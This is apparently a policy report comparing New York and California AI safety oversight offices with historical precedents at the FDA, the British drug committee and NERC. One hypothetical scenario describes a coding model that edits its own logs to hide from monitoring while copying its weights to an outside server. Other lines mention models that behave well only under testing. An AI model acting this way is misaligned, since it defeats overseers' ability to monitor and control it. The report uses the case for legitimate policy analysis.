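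The penalty for not registering is small for a business with over $500 million in revenue. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets it at $1,000 a day, plus an amount equal to any unpaid assessments, so a company that stayed unregistered for a year would owe $365,000 before assessments. The ban on operating without registration would hurt far more if a court enforced it, but a state spokesperson would not explain how enforcement would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

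DIGIT's power to write rules is much more useful. If short incident reports prove uninformative, it can require companies to send more information afterward or to submit their safety frameworks directly, while Cal OES would have to ask the Legislature for such changes. If the federal government creates its own reporting system, both offices could accept a federal standard in place of their own, but only New York's law requires companies to send the state a copy of each federal report. California could therefore stop receiving information without any change to its statute.

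By late 2026 DIGIT was operating, but it was very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on September 21 that Marc Gilman had been appointed deputy director. He had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells compliance software. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that department staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already preparing for the law, and that more full-time staff would join over the following months. By the end of November the registration portal was open. The department had also told companies to file their internal risk summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT could register companies and issue guidance, but it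 had not yet needed to assess a mandatory incident report.

The state budget contains $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act, according to *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* ("New York tightens control over AI") on the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua. If that figure is correct and covers one year, New York is spending slightly more on DIGIT than Congress gave the US testing center for 2026. DIGIT mostly handles registration and reports, which requires fewer rare specialists than testing models does. The state had not announced how many people the office would eventually employ.

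New York Attorney General Letitia James will enforce the RAISE Act in court. On November 17 she announced a unit to lead enforcement of the act and other AI laws. The unit will also provide technical expertise to her other divisions. Ten days later it was still hiring attorneys, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). James had already asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes. New York may therefore receive tips before it has enough lawyers to pursue them.

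### One incident in both states

At noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model they use for programming has been editing its own activity logs. The edits hid its actions from the company's monitoring software while the model copied some of its weights to an outside server. Nobody had been testing the model for deception, and nobody has been hurt. The engineers believe the model could now evade the company's control, and the company's lawyers agree this is a critical safety incident.

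The company has until noon on Thursday, March 4, to report to DIGIT and until March 16 to report to Cal OES. Both offices receive a form with the same few facts, so at first they would know that a model had hidden its actions and copied some of its weights, but probably not how it did so or whether other models could do the same.

DIGIT must review the report and can send it to other government bodies, which could include Cal OES and the federal testing center. An official in New York who acted quickly could warn California twelve days before California's own deadline. Neither state office could order the company to shut the model down, and neither would have a clear right to the logs unless DIGIT had already written a rule requiring that kind of information after an incident.

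The attorneys general could do more if the company had broken a promise in its framework, such as a commitment to store activity logs where models could not edit them. Failing to follow its own framework is a violation in both states, so either attorney general could sue and seek the logs through the lawsuit. If the framework had promised only "appropriate monitoring", there might be no case. This gives companies a reason to make few precise promises, and neither law sets a minimum standard for a framework.

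The company would send its next summary of internal risks to DIGIT by April 30 and to Cal OES on a similar schedule. The company might use it to explain what it had changed, but the laws require only a summary of whatever assessments it carried out. Both states' annual reports must be anonymous, so the public would probably learn of the incident from the company or a leak, if at all.

If the copied model threatened someone's life, both laws would instead give the company 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That is sensible, because the police are better placed than an official who reads reports for DIGIT to stop an attack on a hospital. But the first agency to hear of the worst incidents may have no AI specialists, and the laws do not require it to call the office that has them.

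All of this depends on the company judging that the model's behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If its lawyers had disagreed, it would have filed nothing, and the states would have had to rely on a whistleblower.

### Private auditors in Illinois and California

SB 315 in Illinois has similar requirements and also requires large developers to have independent audits of their safety compliance every year from 2028. The audits address a weakness in the other two laws, under which a company's own account is often the only evidence that it follows its framework. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the company in the March example had stored its logs as promised, before a model tampered with them.

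A compliance audit has a narrower purpose than a safety evaluation. If a company promises in its framework to test for dangerous cyber abilities before each release, an auditor can confirm that it did. But if the test is poor, like the request-refusal test that GLM-5.2 mostly passed, the company could run it faithfully and still miss a serious problem.

The audits would add more to the state's own capacity if officials received the full findings. With complete reports from several companies, officials could compare the companies' methods and learn which safeguards tend to fail. They would learn very little from a statement of compliance alone, and the knowledge would build up instead in the private audit firms that developers pay.

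California passed two laws on private checks in 2026, SB 813 on verification and AB 1405 on registering auditors. Registration lets officials know who is doing this work, which helps when the profession barely exists. It gives them less control than the licensing proposed in the FRONTIER Act. But licensing requires officials who can judge an auditor's methods, and neither Cal OES nor DIGIT has yet shown that it has them. Registration is a reasonable first step for a state with few specialists, provided that someone later compares the auditors' work.

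### Fees and budgets

New York charges large developers the full cost of running its law. The Department of Financial Services divides the office's direct and indirect expenses among them proportionally, but the act does not specify the basis for their shares. If six companies split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1.7 million a year. That is about a third of one percent of revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and a negligible amount for Google.

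This makes DIGIT's funding harder to cut than that of the federal center, whose testing competes with other programs for money from Congress. Cutting DIGIT would save New York taxpayers nothing, because companies pay for it. Its budget can also grow with the work, since the assessment covers whatever the office costs. Cal OES has neither advantage for its work under SB 53, which it must fund from a budget that also covers wildfire and earthquake response.

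Even with fee funding, politicians can still limit what the New York office spends. The state's constitution forbids spending state money without an appropriation, even when the money comes from fees. The assessment also covers only expenses that the department chooses to incur, so a governor who disliked the law could leave posts empty and the companies would receive smaller bills. Lewis also found no reliable evidence that a separate budget line helps agencies survive.

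Fees can also cause problems. DIGIT will collect its money from a handful of companies with good lawyers, and these companies can challenge its expenses as excessive and use each dispute to argue for a smaller office. The department has long charged banks and insurers this way, but those industries have many more companies to share the cost. The risk seems worth taking because payment is compulsory, so a company cannot withdraw its share when it dislikes a finding.

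Neither method of funding protects a state office from Congress. If a federal law displaced the RAISE Act's duties, DIGIT would have little left to administer and so little to charge for.

### Whether the states can test models

Officials can demand documents under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but neither law gives them a right to examine a model. New York officials can also write rules requiring more documents. The provision giving DIGIT its rulemaking power mentions reporting and publication, so a rule requiring companies to hand over unreleased models would probably exceed that power.

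New York is trying to build testing skill at Binghamton University, where its Center for AI Responsibility and Research will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. A group of donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, gave $30 million, and the state university system is adding $25 million in capital, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. The $55 million total is more than five times the US center's annual appropriation, but it is a one-time sum, and capital money usually pays for buildings and equipment, not salaries.

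More than 80 scientists will contribute to the center, though that number may overstate its size, because a professor who contributes to a project is not a full-time tester. The scientists will use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that they can study only what companies make public. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of the center's leaders, told CBS News, in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, that he wants to adapt formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, to stop agents escaping from their test environments. This research is valuable, but officials at DIGIT may not be able to use the results for years.

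Testing public models is still worthwhile. If a company's framework said its safeguards would block help with hacking hospitals, Binghamton researchers could try to get that help from the released model. If they succeeded, DIGIT could refer the result to the attorney general as possible evidence that the company had broken its framework or misled the public. This would require no change in the law and would give university researchers an influence on enforcement that the US center's testers have never had.

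If the state offices tested only the public version of a model, they would have to wait until it was on sale, and they would learn less about what it could do with its safeguards removed. New York could ask developers for the early access that the American and British testers get, but it would be negotiating as a state, without national security agencies behind it. For the next few years, the state offices will mostly read what companies send them.

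Some New York politicians already want stronger oversight. In May 2026 State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the amended RAISE Act, introduced a bill to require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) lists it as still in committee. A broader proposal, RAISE Act 2.0, would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed firms and possibly limit developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Hochul has also mentioned requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch".

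These plans came too early to show that a small office leads to stronger rules. Gounardes introduced his bill four months before DIGIT's first full-time hire, and RAISE Act 2.0 appeared before the office had received any mandatory reports, so neither can have resulted from what its staff learned. The first law did make the second easier to write, because legislators could assign new duties to an existing office. Setting minimum standards would require people who can tell an adequate safety framework from a poor one, and the only full-time employee New York seems to have named so far is a compliance lawyer.

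## The US Food and Drug Administration: from a chemistry bureau to approval power

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. Its forerunner was a group of government chemists who could analyze a product and publish the result but could not keep it off the market. American and British AI testers are in roughly the same position today. Congress expanded the agency's powers in 1906, 1938 and 1962, each time after a scandal or a disaster. Supporters of small AI offices can reasonably treat this as their best precedent, but the process took almost eighty years and the agency lost many fights during it.

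### Harvey Wiley's chemists

Harvey Wiley, a chemistry professor from Purdue University, took over the Agriculture Department's chemical work in 1883. Food companies were using new additives to disguise cheap ingredients, and a jar of "strawberry jam" might contain dyed apple scraps and hayseeds. Shoppers could not detect this without a chemist's laboratory. In 1902 Congress gave Wiley $5,000 to study chemical preservatives. His "poison squad" experiments, in which volunteers ate meals containing the preservatives, drew national attention.

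Wiley used the attention to campaign for a federal law. He lectured around the country, supplied Congress with statistics and organized women's groups to support the law, according to Science History Institute's *Harvey Washington Wiley*. Daniel Carpenter's encyclopedia entry *Pure Food and Drug Act* adds that Wiley experimented with small regulatory programs and helped the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams write his exposés of patent medicines. State food officials wanted federal help, and reputable manufacturers wanted to be rid of competitors who cheated.

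This is the kind of mixed support that Carpenter thinks an agency needs, but Wiley took more than twenty years to turn it into a statute. Members of Congress had introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills since 1879 when Theodore Roosevelt signed one on June 30, 1906. According to the FDA's own history, the final push came from *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the Chicago meatpacking industry. Carpenter instead considers Wiley and his bureau the most important force. Both could be right, since a novel can explain when a law passed without explaining what it contained or who got to enforce it. Still, Carpenter is judging a case that supports his own theory. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap list three competing explanations for the growth of federal regulation, only one of which is public interest.

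The 1906 Act banned adulterated or misbranded food and drugs from interstate trade. Congress could have given enforcement to the Commerce or Interior Department, but it chose Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry. FDA's *Harvey Washington Wiley* attributes this choice to the bureau's scientific qualifications. The benefit of already having an expert office is fairly clear here. But companies could still sell a new drug without getting permission or even testing its safety.

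Most of the bureau's growth came after the law. Between 1906 and 1912, its staff rose from 110 to 146 and its budget from $155,000 to $963,780. The budget grew much faster than the staff, so the 1912 staff count may be incomplete, or much of the money may have gone to laboratories and enforcement.

### Thirty-two years under a weak law

Wiley expected chemists to do most of the enforcing, according to *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, a talk by the FDA historian Junod (2018). They would find violations and explain them to the companies, which would then correct them. Wiley saw little need for lawyers or federal inspectors, but Congress gave him inspectors anyway, and they were soon bringing in samples faster than the chemists could develop methods to test them. Junod still considers the law's first decade a success, because consumers gained confidence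 in what they bought.

Wiley's superiors were another obstacle. The use of preservatives remained controversial, and the secretary of agriculture appointed a board of outside scientists, led by Ira Remsen of Johns Hopkins University, to repeat Wiley's human trials. Repeating the disputed trials was good scientific practice, but the board also gave the secretary an alternative to his chief chemist's advice. Wiley resigned in 1912 and went to run the laboratories of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. The courts had to settle disputes over saccharin, caffeine, bleached flour and benzoate of soda.

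The 1906 Act named the Bureau of Chemistry as its enforcer, but that did not stop Congress from eliminating the bureau through an annual spending bill in the late 1920s, as Wiley complained in *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law*. No House member raised a procedural objection. Enforcement continued in the organization that became the FDA, so the loss of the name did less damage than the gaps in the law.

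Some of those gaps let companies win even when the science was against them. Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy, was sold when insulin was already available. According to an FDA account, the government gave a court evidence that Banbar did not work, but it lost the case because it had not shown that the manufacturer intended to defraud buyers. The FDA could also police labels but not advertising. The seller of Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative, printed almost nothing on the package and claimed on the radio that it cured high blood pressure and kidney trouble. This was drift in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, because Congress had written the law before radio broadcasting began.

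Junod writes that nobody wanted to acknowledge the law's problems until Wiley died in 1930. Wiley was so closely identified with the 1906 Act that his success probably made it harder to replace.

### The reform bill and Elixir Sulfanilamide

In early 1933 Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, went to see Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary of agriculture, about a letter on pesticide residues in fruit. Campbell ended up explaining many other problems with the law and left with permission to draft a replacement. The agency then hired Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter, to explain them to the public.

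The agency also assembled an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products, which a reporter named the American Chamber of Horrors. Every product in it was legal, according to FDA's *Part II*. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Deja Vu FDA* describes one display that paired letters from diabetics thanking the maker of Banbar with the same patients' death certificates. The agency, which had lost in court over Banbar, used the display to argue for a better law. Lamb's book *American Chamber of Horrors* helped win the support of women's groups.

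Manufacturers and advertisers fought the bill, and it stalled for years. By 1937 the two sides had resolved most of their arguments, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), but Congress still had not acted.

That June a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that was very effective against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and shipped it in September as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The law did not require toxicity tests, though a few simple animal experiments would have revealed the danger.

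The FDA learned of the deaths from a New York physician on October 14, after the American Medical Association had identified the poison. The agency sent nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They went through thousands of order slips by hand and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after state authorities jailed him. The agency recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons on the market.

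Those six gallons killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* lists them as 71 adults and 34 children, while Junod puts the total at 107. At the same rate, the full 240 gallons would have killed more than 4,000.

The FDA could seize the drug because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it. This may slightly overstate the case, because the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* records a guilty plea in one case to adulteration as well as misbranding, though the adulteration charge may also have depended on the label. The company's fines came to $26,000, the most anyone had paid under the 1906 Act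 and about $250 for each death.

Campbell immediately used the disaster to argue for the bill. He said publicly that the agency had to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding" and that only a new law would prevent more deaths. In November the Senate asked the Agriculture Department for a full account of the disaster, which gave the department that had drafted the reform a chance to explain why the country needed it.

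The drafters added a section requiring a company to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The company could then sell it if the agency did not object within 60 days. Even then the bill seemed to stall in the Senate. Junod repeats, without vouching for it, a story from Lamb's papers that rumors of a film starring Shirley Temple as a dying child alarmed one of the last holdouts. Franklin Roosevelt signed the act on June 25, 1938.

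### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

When Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960, the agency had only twelve or thirteen medical officers to review new drugs, and several worked half-time, according to her memoir on the FDA's website. The pay was low, and reviewers often left for drug companies. Her supervisors gave her an application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe, because they expected the review to be easy.

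If the agency had let 60 days pass, the manufacturer, Merrell, could have started selling the drug. Kelsey and two colleagues found the application incomplete, and did so again when Merrell sent more information. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and noticed mistakes in the translated studies. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Animals absorbed it poorly, so their tolerance of large doses was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

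Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. She and her colleagues then asked what the drug might do to a fetus during nine months of pregnancy. Merrell would accept a warning label but would not do a study. On November 30, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects.

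Kelsey objected that nobody had shown thalidomide to be safe. She held to that objection for more than a year, which kept the drug off the American market until doctors in Europe had worked out what harm it did. She did not discover that harm herself, and she admitted that the news surprised her.

The agency knew much less about the drug's use in trials. Merrell had given it the names of 30 or 40 investigators, and the FDA learned only after the withdrawal that about a thousand other doctors had received thalidomide. Merrell had told some of them not to bother much with records. *New Rules for New Drugs* reports that about 20,000 Americans took the drug, including 624 women who were reportedly pregnant. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 affected births in the United States, compared with more than 10,000 worldwide.

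By the summer of 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, mainly because he thought prices were too high. Industry lobbying had blocked his proposals, according to Capital & Main. On July 15 the Washington Post ran a front-page story about Kelsey, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that year. According to an FDA oral history, there would probably have been no law without thalidomide, and Congress removed most of Kefauver's price provisions.

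The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments required companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. They also extended the time for review from 60 days to 180. Companies had to submit their studies from the start of human testing, which addressed the problem of the thousand unlisted doctors.

### What the crises did and what the agency did

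| Law | Already in place | What the scandal or disaster added |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Wiley's evidence, his allies and a bureau that could run laboratories | A final push after more than 25 years of bills |
| 1938 | A reform bill, a publicity campaign and a national field staff | Urgency, and the duty to show that a drug was safe before selling it |
| 1962 | Reviewers who could refuse a drug, and Kefauver's hearings | Urgency, and a shift of attention from prices to drug testing |

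The disaster affected the contents of the 1938 law as well as its timing, since the agency's most important new power entered the bill only after the deaths. Because the bill was already in Congress with most of its disputes settled, the drafters could add the power in a new section, and it became law eight months after the deaths. If Congress had started from nothing, it might have taken much longer or passed only a narrow law against poisonous solvents.

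The efficacy rule of 1962 is harder to explain by the thalidomide crisis alone, because the drug did help people sleep and the problem was its safety. The FDA had already begun to consider whether drugs worked, since a dangerous drug may be worth taking if it saves lives. Its commissioner, George Larrick, described this earlier practice to Congress in 1964, in testimony quoted by the Cato Institute, and gave insulin as an example. The agency could not require proof of effectiveness until 1962, when Congress turned this limited practice into a general duty on companies.

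The 1962 law also depended on the legal power Congress had granted in 1938. The government's chemists could have recognized diethylene glycol as a poison in 1937, but Massengill did not have to show them its formula before selling the drug. Kelsey's office was tiny and some of its staff worked part-time, but the manufacturer had to satisfy it before selling, so it was able to stop a drug that had passed without trouble in much of Europe. The FDA's history therefore supports granting legal powers early as much as it supports building expertise early.

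In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter treats the agency's reputation as both the main source of its power and a constraint on it, because an agency famous for stopping thalidomide has a lot to lose if it approves a dangerous drug. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the same history as officials exploiting opportunities to expand their influence. Both accounts hold that officials helped bring about the expansion, and they differ mainly over whether it was good for patients.

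Even this reputation did not give the agency power over everything it regulated. Nachlis (2018), in *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions*, describes largely unsuccessful efforts between 1938 and 1982 to regulate psychiatric drugs once they were on the market. According to the FDA's *Part III*, the public response to the agency's 1973 rules on vitamins and minerals helped lead Congress to forbid it from controlling the potency of dietary supplements.

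### Whether the laws would have passed anyway

Carpenter and Gisela Sin open *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), their study of the 1938 Act, with what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. An expert agency is not essential to this narrative. Carpenter and Sin used the records of the FDA, the American Medical Association and congressional committees, and the papers of Royal Copeland, the bill's Senate sponsor. Such archives are the right place to look for the agency's influence, because newspapers can show when the public became angry but seldom who wrote a particular clause.

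Three kinds of evidence would suggest that Congress would have passed much the same law without the agency:

- drafts of the new-drug section by legislators or doctors who had not worked with the FDA
- letters showing that reluctant legislators changed their minds because of the deaths, without relying on the agency's account of them
- similar laws in countries that had no comparable office

The first two kinds would have to come from the archives, but the third has some support. Norway began requiring approval of drugs before sale in 1928 and Sweden in 1935, according to *Less Is More*, a history of Norwegian drug regulation. Norway was trying to limit the large number of drugs on its market, so a government could adopt the idea without an American-style campaign or a mass poisoning. This would count strongly against the FDA's importance only if Norway also lacked experts of its own. Denmark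 did not require approval until 1954, which suggests that the idea did not spread automatically even among neighbors.

Congress would probably have passed some drug safety law after 1937 even without the FDA, because a hundred deaths from a legal product are hard to ignore. A law as broad as the 1938 Act, with a staff ready to carry it out, seems much less likely without the agency, which began the draft, ran the campaign for it and led the recovery of the elixir. But Kernell's objection to Carpenter's account of the Post Office also applies here. The agency had wanted a new law since 1933 and could not get one until enough legislators wanted it too.

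### An approval regime for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for frontier AI, under which a company could not release a model until a regulator had approved it on the basis of experiments showing that it was safe. The proposal mentions the FDA's success but borrows mostly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It would work in four stages:

1. A developer planning a model above a set amount of computation gets permission to train it, after agreeing on safety and security measures.
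2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets conditions for its use and for continued safety measures.

Some conditions for an FDA-style approval system for AI models already exist. Developers build their models in broadly similar stages, so a regulator would know when to intervene. The cost of training keeps the number of models small, so a regulator would deal with far fewer companies than the FDA does. AI companies know much more about their models than officials do. Drug companies have the same advantage, which is why the FDA makes them supply the evidence.

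The missing condition is a reliable set of tests. *Certified Safe* identifies five main challenges for its proposal, including writing a complete list of safety requirements and finding an experiment to demonstrate each one. Elixir Sulfanilamide would have failed a simple animal test, but there is no equivalent for an AI model that might behave well only while someone is testing it. The other three challenges are companies using unapproved models internally, a computation threshold that also covers safe models, and the burden on American innovation. The Hugging Face break-in made the problem of internal use more pressing, because it began during one of OpenAI's own tests.

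AI models also differ from drugs in ways that make approval before release more valuable. The FDA's staff recovered more than 97 percent of the elixir by going from shop to shop, but no inspector can collect every copy of a model whose weights are public. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a model can help its user attack other people.

*Certified Safe* recommends that agencies, companies and researchers start improving tests now, before an approval regime exists, and the testing institutes are well placed to help. But in 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence and gave officials 60 days to object, even though the science of drug testing was not yet mature. Many of the clinical studies Kelsey read in 1960 were still poor. An AI law could also start with a short review and standards that improve with experience, provided the office had enough staff to meet its deadlines.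 Kelsey recalled constantly fearing that someone would let the 60 days run out and approve a drug by accident, and she understood that this had happened once.

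## Voluntary checks that became law: British drug review and North American grid reliability

In 1964 British drug companies began submitting new medicines to a government committee that had no power to block them. In 1968 American electric utilities agreed to follow common rules for preventing blackouts, with no penalty for breaking them. Both arrangements later became law, the British one within five years and the American one after 37 years. They resemble today's voluntary AI testing more closely than the FDA does, because the companies accepted the checks before anyone could compel them to.

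### The Committee on Safety of Drugs

Until then, a British company could put most new medicines on sale on its own responsibility. Wilson, in *Living with Drugs*, mentions special rules for only a few groups of drugs, such as opiates and antibiotics. After thalidomide, the government asked a panel of medical advisers what to do, and most recommended an expert committee without legal powers. Two dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough.

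Ministers accepted the majority's plan in April 1963, according to Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament. They were already reviewing drug law with a view to legislation, but expected a bill to take a long time and did not want safety checks to wait for it.

The Committee on Safety of Drugs started work at the beginning of 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh professor of therapeutics. Its members were mostly practicing doctors who served part-time and without pay. By 1971 they had a full-time staff of nine doctors and three pharmacists. The Committee's medical assessor, Mansel-Jones (1971), in *Drug Safety Control in the United Kingdom*, describes three stages of review:

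1. Before testing a drug on patients, the company sent in its chemistry and animal studies, including tests for birth defects. The staff considered what the drug promised to do and how wide its margin of safety was likely to be.
2. Before selling the drug, the company sent the results of its trials in patients. Drugs for long-term use, such as contraceptives, also needed further animal studies.
3. Once the drug was on sale, doctors reported suspected adverse reactions to the Committee's monitoring center, and the Committee also drew on intensive monitoring in hospitals.

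Doctors made these reports on yellow cards, which gave British officials a regular way to receive the kind of warning that Kelsey at the FDA had got from a letter in a medical journal. The Committee also advised doctors on drugs already in use. When very high doses of mestranol, an ingredient of many contraceptive pills, damaged the livers of rats, the Committee explained that rats' livers are unusually prone to such reactions and that the evidence did not justify stopping the pill. It still recommended long-term studies of liver function.

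The Committee received 791 submissions in 1968, 848 in 1969 and 714 in 1970, according to Hansard (1972). Eight people, two thirds of the staff, worked on them, so each handled nearly a hundred a year on average. Even so, decisions on whether a drug could go on sale took less than three months on average, according to The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970). An assessor who found a gap in the evidence could telephone the company's medical director. A company with a weak case usually withdrew its application before the Committee could formally reject it.

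Companies complied mainly because they expected Parliament to legislate if they didn't. Wilson and The Spectator both give this explanation, although both articles appeared in the same magazine and were favorable to the scheme. The quick, informal reviews gave companies another reason to keep the scheme going.

In March 1972 the minister responsible, Sir Keith Joseph, told Parliament that over the previous five years companies had accepted every recommendation to restrict sales, add a warning or change a drug's recommended uses. This is a good record, but it doesn't show whether companies would have accepted the most demanding recommendation, to take a drug off the market completely, because neither the Committee nor its successor had recommended that for any product referred to them. Companies had, however, withdrawn some products after informal talks with the staff.

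### The Medicines Act 1968

Kenneth Robinson attacked the voluntary scheme when the government first proposed it, and later, as health minister, replaced it with a law. When he presented the Medicines Bill to the House of Commons in 1968, the Committee had been working well for four years. In its report for 1965, the Committee itself had asked for legislation to make the arrangements permanent, although it wrote that its lack of powers had not hampered it.

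Under the Medicines Act, which became law that October, a company needed a certificate before testing a new drug on patients and a license before selling it. Manufacturers and wholesalers needed licenses too. Officials had to consider whether a drug was safe, whether it worked, and whether the company made it to a proper standard. They could not refuse a license because of a drug's price. A company facing refusal could put its case to the expert committee, then to a new Medicines Commission, and could ask the High Court to quash a decision that broke the law.

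Licensing began on September 1, 1971, and much of the voluntary scheme carried over.

| | Voluntary scheme | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Dunlop chaired the Committee on Safety of Drugs | Dunlop agreed to chair the Medicines Commission |
| Expert advice | The Committee and its subcommittees | The Committee on Safety of Medicines, with a similar structure |
| Before trials in patients | Informal clearance | Clinical trial certificate |
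| Before sale | Informal clearance | Product license |
| After sale | Reports from doctors | Reports from doctors |
| Factories | No independent check that small producers met official standards | Licenses and an inspectorate, starting with five inspectors |

Robinson also planned to combine the expert committees' staff with the licensing staff, so that companies would still deal with people who knew the experts' views. In an answer recorded in Hansard (1978), a minister confirmed that the old Committee's safety requirements broadly matched those for a license. The experts' advice now carried legal weight. By July 1972 the licensing authority had followed it on every substantive application for a new product, apart from any changes on appeal, according to Hansard (1972).

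Critics of the Act were partly right about red tape. Submissions fell from about 69 a month in the first eight months of 1971 to 37 a month in the last four, although companies may have hurried to apply under the old system, or officials may have counted applications differently. In a 1980 survey, the economists Hartley and Maynard (1982) found such serious delays to clinical trials that they discussed returning to a voluntary scheme. By the time they published, the government had greatly reduced the delays by exempting suitable trials from needing a certificate. *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987) concluded that the Act had lasted well but that the licensing office was becoming overloaded.

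Ministers began their review before the Committee existed, so its success cannot explain why they first considered a law. But the Committee's experience helped them write a better one. Robinson told the Commons that if he had introduced the bill four years earlier, without that experience, "it would have been a less good Bill", according to Hansard's *Medicines Bill*. The scheme may also have delayed the law by making it less urgent. In 1970 The Spectator was still citing the Committee's record as a reason not to replace it, much as British ministers now point to the AI Security Institute when asked about regulation. The delay was probably short, though, because the bill had more than a hundred clauses and the government had always expected it to take time.

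### Electricity rules without penalties

Electric utilities in North America share connected transmission lines. When one line fails, its power shifts to others, which may then overload and fail. In 1965 a failure of this kind blacked out much of the northeastern United States. The industry responded on June 1, 1968, by founding the National Electric Reliability Council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

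NERC and its nine regional organizations maintained guides for planning and running the grid, but could not punish a utility that ignored them. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) explains that compliance depended on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. A utility had good reason to want its neighbors to follow the guides, but less reason to follow them itself when that was expensive, since some of the benefit went to other companies' customers.

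Grid reliability standards remained voluntary after a blackout in New York City in 1977. Congress gave the federal government the power to propose voluntary standards, but according to NERC the government never used it.

The industry changed its mind about voluntary rules in the 1990s, when utilities that had cooperated as local monopolies began to face competition. A company that spent money on reliability could now lose business to one that didn't. In 1997 and 1998, a panel set up by NERC and a task force advising the Energy Department both concluded that the rules should be mandatory. NERC led the drafting of a law, borrowing from the way stock exchanges police their members under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision.

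The hardest arguments were over the role of the states and NERC's regional bodies. In February 1999 NERC's board approved a compromise text. Its supporters included private, public and cooperative utilities, large industrial customers, the Canadian industry and the energy trader Enron. Several bills in Congress, among them the Clinton administration's, included the text, but none passed. The bills would also have restructured the electricity industry, so the reliability rules may have stalled because of disputes that had little to do with them.

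### August 14, 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003, cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. American and Canadian investigators traced it to three failures. Utilities had let trees grow into transmission lines. Their operators lacked adequate alarms and other tools to monitor the grid, and they had too little training to react in time and warn neighboring operators.

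ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* reported that soon afterward NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said that either someone had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. Investigators found that utilities had broken NERC's standards and that the violations had contributed directly to the blackout. NERC's own report added that earlier large blackouts had involved the same problems with trees, tools and training. This was unusually clear evidence against the voluntary system, because the industry had already identified the dangers and written rules about them.

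The investigators' first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory. Congress did so almost two years after the blackout, in the Energy Policy Act of August 8, 2005, which used NERC's 1999 text nearly word for word.

### How the industry's standards became binding

The 2005 Act divides the work between NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had mainly regulated energy markets until then.

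1. NERC drafts a standard with utilities and other interested groups, and the public can comment.
2. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It must give weight to NERC's technical judgment, except on how a standard affects competition, and it cannot rewrite the text.
3. Regional bodies audit companies and penalize violations. Companies can appeal to FERC, which can also investigate on its own.

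FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem, and can set a deadline.

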